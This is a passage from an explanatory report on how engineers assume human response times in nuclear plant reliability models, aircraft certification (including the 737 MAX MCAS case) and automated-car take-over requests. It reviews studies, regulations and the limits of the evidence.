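The best-known generic curves come from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). On their standard diagnosis curve, a crew has a 1 in 10 chance of not having diagnosed an abnormal event after 10 minutes, 1 in 100 after 20 minutes and 1 in 1,000 after 30. Analysts can use a higher or lower curve depending on how well crews know the event. THERP is based partly on expert judgement and partly on sparse data, much of it from the 1960s and from outside the nuclear industry.

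A generic curve does not account for how long the particular task takes. Suppose one task has a median of one minute and another a median of five, both with a σ of 0.7. For the first, the lognormal formula gives a failure probability of 0.0005 at ten minutes, compared with THERP's 0.1. For the second, it gives 0.005 at 30 minutes, five times THERP's 0.001. If the assumed medians and spread are right, the generic curve overestimates the failure probability for the quick task and underestimates it for the slow one.

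Kancev and Hausherr replaced the THERP diagnosis curve with HCR/ORE for 25 operator actions in a risk model of the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, where both work. They kept THERP for carrying out the actions. The model's estimated frequency of reactor core damage fell by about a third, but the failure probabilities of individual actions changed in both directions. One fell from 0.014 to 0.0034, and another rose from 0.047 to 0.32.

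This shows how much the choice of curve can matter, but not which curve is more accurate. Many of the medians are round numbers, such as two or five minutes, which look more like estimates than measurements. Kancev and Hausherr also adjusted them for experience, stress and interface, using the 1984 factors that EPRI's experiments had not supported. Their software still lets an analyst set the spread using either Rasmussen's levels or the timing of cues, and they chose the timing of cues.

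The labels are also still used in other tools. Kohlhepp (2005), in *Evaluation of the Use of Engineering Judgments*, examined a program that EPRI developed to make analysts' results more consistent. Its users still had to classify actions as skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based. For HCR/ORE, the program set σ using a decision tree about procedures, training and stress. Training and stress thus affected the calculation again, but through the spread instead of the median.

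He and Söffker again tried to quantify the levels, using error rates instead of response times. They took tasks from three existing databases, assigned each task to a level, and averaged the resulting ranges of error probability.

| Level | Range of error probability |
|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.00007 to 0.0053 |
| Rule-based | 0.001 to 0.033 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.003 to 0.5 |

The error-rate ranges rise from skill- to rule- to knowledge-based behaviour, as expected, but they overlap a good deal. A task that people get wrong once in 200 attempts could belong to any of the three levels. He and Söffker accept this overlap and conclude that the levels form a continuum.

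The order is also less informative than it looks, because they classified the tasks themselves. In one case they applied Hannaman's decision tree to routine tests that operators had failed to carry out. They counted the procedure as "unavailable" because the operators had not followed it, which made the tests rule-based. Another analyst might reasonably have counted it as available. The three databases are also not independent. One, from the Savannah River nuclear site in the United States, drew partly on THERP, another of the three, and partly on HCR itself. Some of the agreement between the levels and the error rates may therefore come from HCR's 1984 assumptions.

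The US regulator's own newer method does not give each level a curve. It is called the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, or IDHEAS. In the version for plants at full power, the NRC has analysts first assess whether an action is feasible at all, and then map the crew's route through the procedures as a tree of possible responses. A later general version separates being late from being wrong. It combines the two as

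P = 1 − (1 − P_t)(1 − P_c)

P_t is the probability that the crew needs more time than it has, taking into account uncertainty about both times. P_c is the probability that the crew fails even with enough time, for example by missing a cue or misunderstanding it. If P_t is 0.05 and P_c is 0.02, the total probability of failure is about 0.07. A longer time limit reduces P_t but may not reduce P_c.

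Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, still names the lack of validated models and data as a main obstacle in human reliability analysis, and better structure does not supply the missing data.

### Does the failure of the curves refute the taxonomy?

Defenders of Rasmussen's taxonomy can reasonably reply that EPRI's experiments tested three particular curves that other people had added to it. Even if those curves fail, some operators may still recognise a fault while others have to reason about it.

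The experiments may also have been a poor test of the levels. EPRI used the experiments to estimate times for actions that written procedures call for, so most of the behaviour was probably rule-based. If so, they could show little about how knowledge-based behaviour differs.

Another problem is that the HCR model gave each task one level, whereas Rasmussen's levels depend on the person and the moment. Reliability methods often assume that crews with the same event, instruments, procedures and training differ only at random. Joe and Boring (2014), in *Individual Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, accept this for routine actions but note that several studies have found real differences between operators, especially in complex situations. Suppose half the crews recognise a fault and take a median of 30 seconds, while the other half have to work it out and take a median of 180 seconds,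 with a σ of 0.4 in each half. If an analyst pools their times, σ rises to almost 1, and the difference between the levels appears only as an unusually wide spread for a single task.

Researchers could try to identify the level of behaviour more directly, by asking crews to think aloud or by recording what information they use. *EEG-Based Cognitive Control Behaviour Assessment* looks for signs of the three levels in the brain activity of professional air traffic controllers. A fair test would use such evidence to assign each response to a level without looking at how long it took, and then compare the times. The NRC has reported on an international study that tested reliability methods as a whole, by comparing their predictions with what crews did in simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

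If the level depends on the operator and the moment, a designer cannot know it in advance and use it to set a time limit. There is no good evidence that a task's level is enough to set a time limit. It is still plausible that reasoning is usually slower than following a rule, and EPRI's experiments did not really test this weaker claim.

A designer can still use the levels to tell when a measurement does not apply. In the invented plant, the median of 20 seconds came from drills with a clogged meter, where operators had a rule to follow. They have no rule when both meters show low flow and the vessel is getting colder, so the median does not apply to that fault. The designer would have to either time operators on it without warning them or assume that many will not finish in 60 seconds.

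## How long do aircraft designers assume a pilot needs?

When American test pilots test an autopilot failure, they leave the controls alone for a set time before starting to recover. They often allow one second for recognition and three for *reaction time*, which in aviation guidance covers only the time after the pilot recognises the fault. The assumed response time is therefore four seconds.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives its assumed pilot response times in advisory circulars, which describe one acceptable way to comply with its regulations. The regulation on autopilots, *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329*, requires that a malfunctioning autopilot not endanger the aircraft, and assumes only that the pilot begins to correct it "within a reasonable period of time". The current circular is *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014). It allows the pilot at least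 one second to recognize the malfunction and then one to three seconds to react, depending on the phase of flight, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a study by the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA.

### Where the three seconds came from

The three-second delay dates back at least to the FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1968). That circular cites no measurements of pilots and says only that the delay had been "considered an acceptable value on past type certification programs". The number therefore rested on precedent, much like the nuclear industry's ten-minute rule.

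From 1968, the circular measured the delay from the pilot's recognition of the fault. Earlier programmes had measured it from the aircraft's first response to the fault, which engineers detected with an accelerometer or other instruments. The starting point changed because a pilot on an ordinary flight has no such instruments, and first learns of the fault when the aircraft leaves its path, the controls move oddly or a warning comes on.

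| Phase of flight | Delay after recognition |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise and descent | 3 s |
| Turns and other manoeuvres | 1 s |
| Instrument approach | 1 s |
| Lowest part of the approach, flown by sight | none |

The FAA considered these delays reasonable because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and its autopilot at all times. In the circular, the FAA also told engineers not to warn the test pilot before introducing a fault in tests during an approach.

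In a test of this kind, the pilot waits out the delay and then recovers, and engineers check that the aircraft has not exceeded its structural or speed limits or strayed dangerously from its path. This shows what happens to the aircraft when the pilot takes four seconds to respond, but not whether pilots do respond in that time.

### From a test delay to a design assumption

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and it worked only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from either of two angle sensors could trigger it, so a single faulty sensor could cause MCAS to push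 the nose down unnecessarily.

An international panel that reviewed the aircraft's certification described how the four seconds entered the design. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the reasoning amounts to one multiplication:

stabiliser movement = rate × (recognition time + reaction time)

0.27 degrees per second × (1 + 3) seconds = 1.08 degrees

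An erroneous activation looked manageable because a pilot should easily overcome a movement of about one degree. But the four seconds now served as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond, although the guidance had been written for test pilots who already know what kind of fault to expect.

The prediction affected how dangerous Boeing judged the fault to be. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this step in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement, be able to counter it with the normal controls and without exceptional skill or strength, immediately trim away any extra force on the control column, and follow a memorised procedure. On that basis it classified the fault as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined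 how much protection the equipment, procedures and training had to provide, so if the assumption about pilots was wrong, the level of protection was likely to be wrong too.

Boeing put pilots in a simulator to check its assumptions. It moved the simulated stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have used, so the pilots felt the column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause this in a real aircraft, so the pilots did not get the other alerts the sensor would set off. The test therefore showed how pilots handle a moving stabiliser when they have no other alerts to deal with.

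The same three seconds appear in a separate rule on how an aircraft handles when its stabiliser is badly set. Boeing met that rule by testing with the stabiliser 0.6 degrees off, which is how far the pilots' electric trim moves it in three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second. MCAS would have moved it 0.81 degrees in the same time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that Boeing had not used the faster rate, even though a failure could move the stabiliser that fast.

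### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, one of the angle-of-attack sensors gave a falsely high reading from about the time of take-off.

The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. Alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's side disagreed with those on the other side. The Ethiopian crew also got a general caution alert. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down.

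On the Ethiopian flight, the first push lasted nine seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser moved about 2.4 degrees, more than twice the movement in the four-second calculation. The captain began to trim the nose back up about three seconds after the push ended, roughly twelve seconds after the stabiliser had started to move. The crew was responding before then, because somebody had to pull harder on the column to keep the aircraft climbing, but Boeing had assumed that the pilot would also re-trim immediately.

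If a pilot trimmed against MCAS and the sensor reading stayed high, the software waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few pushes. The four-second calculation covers one push and one response, so it cannot represent a crew who respond correctly many times before falling behind.

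The memorised procedure was for a runaway stabiliser, in which the pilot switches off the electric trim and turns a wheel by hand. Boeing expected pilots to recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds and then stopped, or stopped sooner if the pilot trimmed, so the movement may not have looked continuous. The draft operating manual described MCAS, but the description was removed during certification. In Rasmussen's terms, Boeing counted on rule-based behaviour, but the signs in the cockpit matched several different rules.

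A different Lion Air crew had flown the first aircraft the day before with the same fault. After several nose-down pushes, the captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The crew worked through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and landed safely. Their flight shows that pilots could survive the fault, but it doesn't show that they could identify it in four seconds.

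After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded version of the runaway procedure that described the symptoms of a false sensor reading. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight recorder indicates that they used them. But the stabiliser was still set partly nose-down, and with the electric trim off, the crew could correct it only with the hand wheel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up and the stabiliser gets further from its proper setting. A slow response therefore leaves the crew with harder work and less time to do it. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before the crash, so the switches were probably back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

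The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately allowed for the effect of several alerts at once in its assumptions. The NTSB stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigations in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

### What the international review found

The international panel had members from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries and regions. It looked for studies that supported the guidance on recognition and reaction times and found none. It also could not establish what the guidance was based on.

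The panel did find evidence against the numbers, including the experiments with light-aircraft pilots and Casner's with 747 pilots, in which some responses took far longer than four seconds. It also doubted that the reason given in 1968 still held. Autopilots have become so reliable, and cockpit alerts so much better, that a designer can no longer assume a pilot is watching the automation as closely as before. Automation can also hide a fault, as the autopilot did at first with the runaway trim in the light-aircraft experiments.

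The panel noted that the guidance requires manufacturers to justify the recognition time they assume only if it is shorter than one second. A manufacturer can therefore assume one second without justification, even for a subtle fault that a crew might take a minute to notice.

Panel members recommended that the FAA set recognition and reaction times from scientific studies that take account of surprise and of the conditions in which faults occur. Manufacturers should supply validated times for each failure, with all the alerts that would accompany it, and test pilots should wait for that validated time before they recover. Members also asked the FAA to review Boeing's four-second figure for a runaway stabiliser. (The panel did not have to agree on its recommendations, so some may reflect the views of only part of it.)

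Longer estimates had been available for decades. *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a literature review for the FAA (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), describes simulator studies from the early 1980s of alerts that require immediate action. Pilots took two or three seconds to detect the message, five or six to decide what to do and one or two to start doing it. The researchers concluded that designers should allow eight to eleven seconds. On the Ethiopian flight, the first push was nearly over after eight seconds and had ended by eleven.

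Accident investigators have also had to assume response times. When the NTSB studied whether the airliner that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 could have reached an airport, it allowed the crew 35 seconds to recognise the bird strike, understand how much thrust they had lost and choose a course of action. This figure did not come from referenced data either, as Cardosi and colleagues point out, but it is at least closer to what the task involves.

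### The case for a fixed delay

A fixed delay is still useful because it makes test results comparable. If every test pilot recovered as fast as possible, an aircraft would look safer when tested by a quick pilot than by a slow one. When every pilot waits three seconds, engineers can compare two autopilots, or two versions of one, and a regulator can hold manufacturers to the same standard. GAMA accepts that designers may keep using standard times, provided they validate them for the particular failure.

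This is a good argument for having a standard number, but it would work equally well if the number were ten. It supports the delay only as a test condition, because tests can be comparable even if the delay doesn't match what airline crews do.

Another argument for Boeing's assumption is that the required response was a short procedure pilots had memorised, and pilots usually carry out such procedures quickly once they know which one they need. Four seconds may have been reasonable for a stabiliser that runs away without stopping in an otherwise quiet cockpit. But memorising a procedure speeds up only the steps after recognition, and on the accident flights the difficulty was largely in working out which of several problems to deal with first.

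### Test pilots and airline pilots

The people who try out a new design are usually test pilots. *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Airbus A320 simulator experiment mentioned earlier, which compared eight Chinese test pilots with eight airline pilots. All 16 had been A320 captains. Each flew the simulator for half an hour to get used to it, then faced three problems.

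In one, a wind shear warning came on during take-off, and the pilot had to push the throttles fully forward. In another, the stabiliser jammed during the approach, a warning appeared on the screen, and the pilot had to press the trim switch. In the third, the tubes that measure airspeed became blocked at 5,000 feet, and no warning appeared. The pilot had to notice that the speed shown did not match how the aircraft was flying, and level off.

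| Problem | Test pilots, mean | Airline pilots, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Wind shear, with a warning | 3.96 s | 4.05 s |
| Jammed stabiliser, with a warning | 5.54 s | 4.86 s |
| Unreliable airspeed, no warning | 23.38 s | 42.63 s |

When there was a warning, the response times of airline pilots and test pilots did not differ significantly. Without one, the airline pilots took nearly twice as long as the test pilots. A manufacturer that tried a subtle fault only on test pilots could therefore badly underestimate how long airline pilots need to respond, though test pilots might give a fair estimate for a fault with a clear alarm.

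The pilots were rested, knew they were in an experiment and had instructions to deal with unexpected events. Even with a warning, the airline pilots took about four seconds on average to respond to wind shear, so roughly half of them probably took longer. For the jammed stabiliser, the standard deviation of their response times was 0.58 seconds. If those times follow a normal curve, only about one airline pilot in fourteen would have responded within four seconds. Groups of eight are too small to give the exact share, but four seconds looks more like a good response time to a clear alarm than a cautious allowance for a slow response.

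Response times also did not reflect a difference in skill between the airline pilots and the test pilots. In the wind shear, both groups pushed the throttles forward equally fast, but the airline pilots then strayed an average of 3.6 degrees from the required climb angle, compared with 2.3 degrees for the test pilots.

Zheng and colleagues explain their results with Rasmussen's levels. They suggest that test pilots meet unusual conditions so often that spotting a hidden fault is rule-based for them, while it may still be knowledge-based for airline pilots. This is plausible, but they assigned the levels after seeing the results and did not record how the pilots reasoned. The test pilots also had more flying experience, about 10,700 hours on average against 7,300 for the airline pilots, which could account for part of the gap.

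### Collision-avoidance advisories

Pilots can respond very fast when an alert tells them exactly what to do. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft. It first issues a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look out for another aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, which commands a manoeuvre such as a climb or descent. The crew do not have to diagnose anything, and they have practised the manoeuvre in training.

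The system's designers assume that the pilot will begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Cardosi and colleagues report a 1989 simulator study in which pilots moved the controls one to seven seconds after the advisory appeared, so at least one pilot took longer than designers now assume. In a later study the average was under two seconds, but those pilots had seen a traffic advisory for 40 seconds beforehand and received several resolution advisories in one session. Pilots took longer when the system reversed its command, for example from a descent to a climb.

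All of these times come from simulators, where pilots nearly always try to follow the system's commands. On ordinary flights, some crews respond late and some do not comply at all. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their collision-avoidance system had commanded a climb. An assumed response time of five seconds does not account for crews who hear two conflicting commands and follow the wrong one.

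The assumed response times are similar, at five seconds for an advisory and four for a runaway stabiliser, but the tasks differ. The advisory names the action, whereas the crew on the 737 MAX had to work it out from alerts that described symptoms. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop standards for tools that would show pilots the most urgent action when several alerts come on together.

Some evidence suggests that such tools help. In a French simulator experiment described by Cardosi and colleagues, the autopilot levelled the aircraft off during a descent to keep it from going too fast. Only 7 of 16 pilots understood what had happened and slowed down, after 18 seconds on average. When the display showed the conflict between the pilot's settings and the automation, every pilot responded correctly, and faster.

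### What has changed since the accidents

Boeing redesigned MCAS before the 737 MAX returned to service. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep. These changes made safety less dependent on how quickly the pilot responds.

A Senate Commerce Committee report found that, during recertification, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If pilots are steered towards the right response in such tests, their measured response times are no more reliable than assumed ones.

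In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which ordered an expert review of the pilot response times that manufacturers and the FAA rely on, including for failures that set off several conflicting alerts. The Act required manufacturers to evaluate new aircraft with airline pilots of varying experience. It also directed the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers that significantly change an existing design to assess the effects of failures using realistic response times.

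Under the U.S. Code, the manufacturer of a new airliner will have to show that it has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. It must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method of validation, and take account of the scientific consensus on pilot response times. This requirement does not take effect until the day after the FAA issues the regulations that are meant to follow the expert review.

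Manufacturers must also give the FAA safety-critical information about a new airliner, including how its systems can fail, according to an FAA notice. According to another notice, they must report any later discovery, or change to the design or analysis, that would materially alter what they submitted. This would help with a system like MCAS, which Boeing extended to low speeds during development while the FAA's specialists had only a partial understanding of it.

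The FAA has also updated some of its broader safety rules, with new standards for the design and operation of large aircraft published in the Federal Register (2024). The FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) describes one recent amendment as addressing "system safety process improvements". In November 2026 the FAA still listed its 2014 autopilot circular, which contains the older guidance on timing, as active.

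Industry agrees that the evidence needs to improve. GAMA recommends that manufacturers develop a common method for demonstrating realistic response times, using representative pilots in a realistic setting, and feed the results back into the design. The method would cover both recognition and reaction, and include surprise.

Cardosi and colleagues, reviewing the evidence for the FAA, concluded that there was too little published research to check manufacturers' assumptions about how long pilots need. Manufacturers time pilots when they develop new systems, but they treat the results as proprietary and rarely publish them. Times measured in one group of pilots may also not apply to another.

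Small samples are a further obstacle. When the FAA evaluates what training a new aircraft requires, its tests usually involve two or three crews besides its own pilots. If manufacturers tested response times on that scale, they would learn little about slow crews.

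## How much warning does a driver need to take over from an automated car?

Few published studies show how quickly airline pilots respond to faults, but more than a hundred have timed drivers taking over from automated cars. The car sends a *take-over request*, usually a sound with a symbol on the display, and the driver has to resume control.

A car with Level 2 automation steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching and do something else until the car signals the driver to take over. Unlike a pilot, who must still monitor the autopilot, a Level 3 driver may have been reading for half an hour when the signal comes.

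### Hands on the wheel

After a takeover request, the driver has to look up, put down whatever they are holding, and return their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. They also have to work out what the traffic is doing, choose whether to brake or steer, and act. They can do some of these steps at the same time, such as reaching for the wheel while looking at the road.

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed each step of the takeover separately. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator without motion, on a motorway at 120 km/h. Some drove by hand, while others let the car drive and watched the road, read articles or played Tetris on a tablet. The table gives the results for the most distracted drivers.

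| Step | Time by which 90% had done it |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First glances at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s |

Many of these drivers had probably taken control before they knew what was behind them or how fast they were going. Having their hands on the wheel showed only that they were ready to steer. A driver can glance at a mirror without understanding the traffic, but cannot know whether another car is about to overtake without looking.

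Automation explains only part of the delay, because people driving by hand also took some time to check the mirror and speedometer in the same situations. The distracted drivers were up to five seconds slower. Drivers who had been watching the road completed the physical steps much faster, and about 90% of those who had been monitoring the car had their hands on the wheel within 2.5 seconds.

Most researchers define *take-over time* as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, often a turn of the wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%. It does not include the time the driver then needs to complete the manoeuvre.

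### Five seconds or seven

The thresholds of 2 degrees and 10% come from an influential experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back*. In a moving simulator at BMW, 32 employees rode at 120 km/h in an automated car while doing a visual search task on a screen. The experimenters told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a crash that blocked the way. The takeover request sounded at that moment, either five or seven seconds before the car would reach the crash. The middle lane was free, so drivers could either stop or steer around it.

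With five seconds' warning, drivers braked after an average of 2.1 seconds or steered after 2.3. With seven seconds' warning, they braked after an average of 3.1 seconds or steered after 3.7. They used part of the extra two seconds to decide and part to carry out the manoeuvre.

The faster responses were generally worse. Drivers with five seconds' warning braked more often and checked their mirrors less. Some stopped unnecessarily, and two swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot if there had been one.

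Another group drove by hand and met the same crash without a warning sound. Their manoeuvres were much gentler.

| Time before reaching the crash | Peak acceleration after automation | Peak acceleration when driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 6.8 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
| 7 s | 5.7 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Even with seven seconds, drivers coming out of automation manoeuvred more violently than manual drivers who had only five. The difference in peak acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant, but with groups of 15 and 13 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Gold and colleagues also left out four people who had already noticed the crash.

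Later researchers often used seven seconds as a standard warning, though this experiment gives little reason to think it is enough.

### Drivers who set their own pace

Most takeover requests may have nothing to do with a crash. For example, a car can prompt the driver to take over well before its motorway exit. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied this kind of handover with 26 people in a simulated automated car at 70 mph. They either monitored the car or read a newspaper, and resumed control when prompted. No obstacle lay ahead, so they could take as long as they liked.

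The University of Southampton's research summary *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports take-over times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so these drivers can hardly have forgotten that they would have to take over, whereas on an ordinary journey they might wait an hour for the first request.

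A driver who took 25.7 seconds to take over may not have needed that long, and might have braked within three seconds if a lorry had stopped ahead. But Eriksson and Stanton argued that designers should not apply times from emergencies to routine handovers. A driver who gets only seven seconds before an exit may swerve or brake hard. That can be acceptable when it prevents a crash, but otherwise it needlessly endangers other people on the road.

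### The average of 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average take-over times, one for each group of drivers or set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45.

That standard deviation measures the spread among the averages, not among individual drivers. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The highest came from an experiment in which the car counted down for 60 seconds, and the standard deviation among those drivers was 9.3 seconds. Groups with slower averages also tended to vary more, so a change that raises the average probably delays the slowest drivers by even more.

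To isolate the effect of each condition, Zhang and colleagues compared groups that differed in only one respect within the same study.

| Change | Average effect on mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone, tablet or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a device in the hands | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
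| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, anticipation and sound each come from five studies or fewer. The effect of handheld devices is better supported. Zhang and colleagues recommended that drivers not hold a device when an urgent request is possible, and suggested a mounted display instead.

Practice effects are a reason to distrust the overall average. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under more than one condition, so many of the recorded times came from drivers who had just practised taking over, whereas the owner of an automated car may go for weeks without a takeover request.

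Age had no consistent effect on take-over time, although older people have slower simple reactions. Zhang and colleagues suggested that take-over times depend largely on how urgently drivers want to act, and that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

Only five of the studies used real cars. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) compared the 2.72 seconds with an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 take-overs reported by four vehicle manufacturers. They concluded that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. But the manufacturers' figures probably come from test drivers who were watching the road and expecting trouble, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary driver who is reading would respond in a real car.

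### Why a shorter warning produces a faster response

Researchers call the time available the *time budget*. The experimenter sets it, and it affects the measured take-over time. The table shows results from several experiments that Liang and colleagues list.

| Year published | Time available | Mean take-over time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 (Gold and colleagues) | 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s |
| 2017 | 4.5, 7.5 s | 2.07, 1.91 s |
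| 2021 | 4, 8 s | 2.28, 2.80 s |
| 2022 | 4, 7 s | 1.75, 1.79 s |
| 2023 | 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s |
| 2024 | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s |

In most of these experiments, drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, although the effect was sometimes tiny and was reversed in the 2017 experiment. Take-over time rose much less than the time available. In the 2024 experiment, drivers given the longest warning had 12 more seconds than those given the shortest, but took only one second longer to act.

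Zhang and colleagues explained the pattern using Summala's distinction, drawn for ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can act and how fast they have reason to. Drivers with plenty of time check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over, but they skip these steps when time is short.

The slowest drivers can also be missing from the results. If a car will hit an obstacle after 5 seconds, the experimenter cannot record a take-over time of 6 seconds. Suppose five drivers would take 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 seconds, however urgent the situation. With 12 seconds available, their mean is 5 seconds. With 5 seconds available, the two slowest crash before responding, and the mean of the other three is 3 seconds. The shorter warning appears to have made people faster, although no driver responded any sooner. Zhang and colleagues noted that some drivers in the published studies never responded,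 and that the reported averages exclude them.

If drivers respond in an average of three seconds in a test with seven seconds' warning, the other four seconds are not all spare, because drivers need some of that time to complete the manoeuvre. With only four seconds' warning, drivers would probably respond even faster, so the results would look better even though the take-overs were more dangerous. To find out whether a warning is long enough, a designer has to count collisions and missed responses and look at how hard drivers brake and whether they check for other cars. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their analysis could not show how much time is safe, because crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

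### The ten-second rule for automated lane keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a minimum warning time for Level 3 cars with automated lane keeping systems. These systems control steering and speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original regulation took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

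The regulation calls a take-over request a *transition demand*. If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which can end with a stop in its own lane or, if the car can change lanes, somewhere safer such as the hard shoulder. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before beginning this manoeuvre, unless the car or its automation has a severe failure.

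The regulation was still in use in 2026. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties and shows notices of further amendments as late as January 2026. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, names it as the standard for approving these cars.

Ten seconds is nearly four times the average in the 129 studies. In Kuehn and colleagues' simulator, 90% of the distracted drivers had switched off the automation within seven to eight seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds before 90% had looked at the mirror and speedometer. The simulated car sometimes had to stop itself because nobody had taken over within ten seconds, and Kuehn and colleagues concluded that ten seconds was too short for some drivers. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took more than 20 seconds.

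These comparisons make the rule look harsher than it is. In the BMW experiment, a driver who did nothing would have hit the wreck. The regulation requires the car to keep driving safely during the demand, avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. A driver who takes longer than ten seconds to respond will usually find that the car is slowing down or has stopped, which is still a risk on a motorway.

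The car has to deal with some hazards itself, whatever the driver is doing. At 130 km/h it travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, and a load falling from a lorry, one of the regulation's examples of an unplanned event, may happen much closer than that.

The rule is less helpful for drivers who respond too soon. They can override the system at any time, so a driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds may not know what is in the next lane. The regulation does require the car to shut off whatever the driver is watching on its built-in displays as soon as the demand begins, but a driver with a phone or a newspaper still has to put it down.

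The introduction to the regulation gives the general aim of handing over safely and stopping the car if the driver doesn't respond properly, but it doesn't explain the choice of ten seconds. The number agrees with some of the research. A 2017 review of 17 studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate, although the driver's state and the circumstances also mattered. This doesn't show that regulators chose the number because of such evidence.

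### A different warning for each driver

Liang and colleagues argue against any fixed warning time. Recommendations in the studies they reviewed ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies tested different people in different traffic and partly because they used different measures of success. A study that measures drivers' comfort, for example, may recommend a longer warning than one that counts collisions.

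They propose that the car should predict how long its driver will take and add a margin:

time available = predicted take-over time + buffer

In ten of the studies, the recommended warning was on average six seconds longer than the typical take-over time. The typical take-over time was 2.65 seconds, so most of the warning was this six-second buffer. If cameras show that a driver is holding a tablet and the car predicts a take-over time of four seconds, adding the same buffer would mean sending the request ten seconds ahead.

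Liang and colleagues expect takeover results to improve as the warning gets longer, up to a point, and then to decline slowly. The decline may occur because a driver who gets a request long before anything happens takes it for a false alarm. They based this curve on a qualitative reading of the literature and have not yet fitted it to data, so designers can't use it to find the best warning length.

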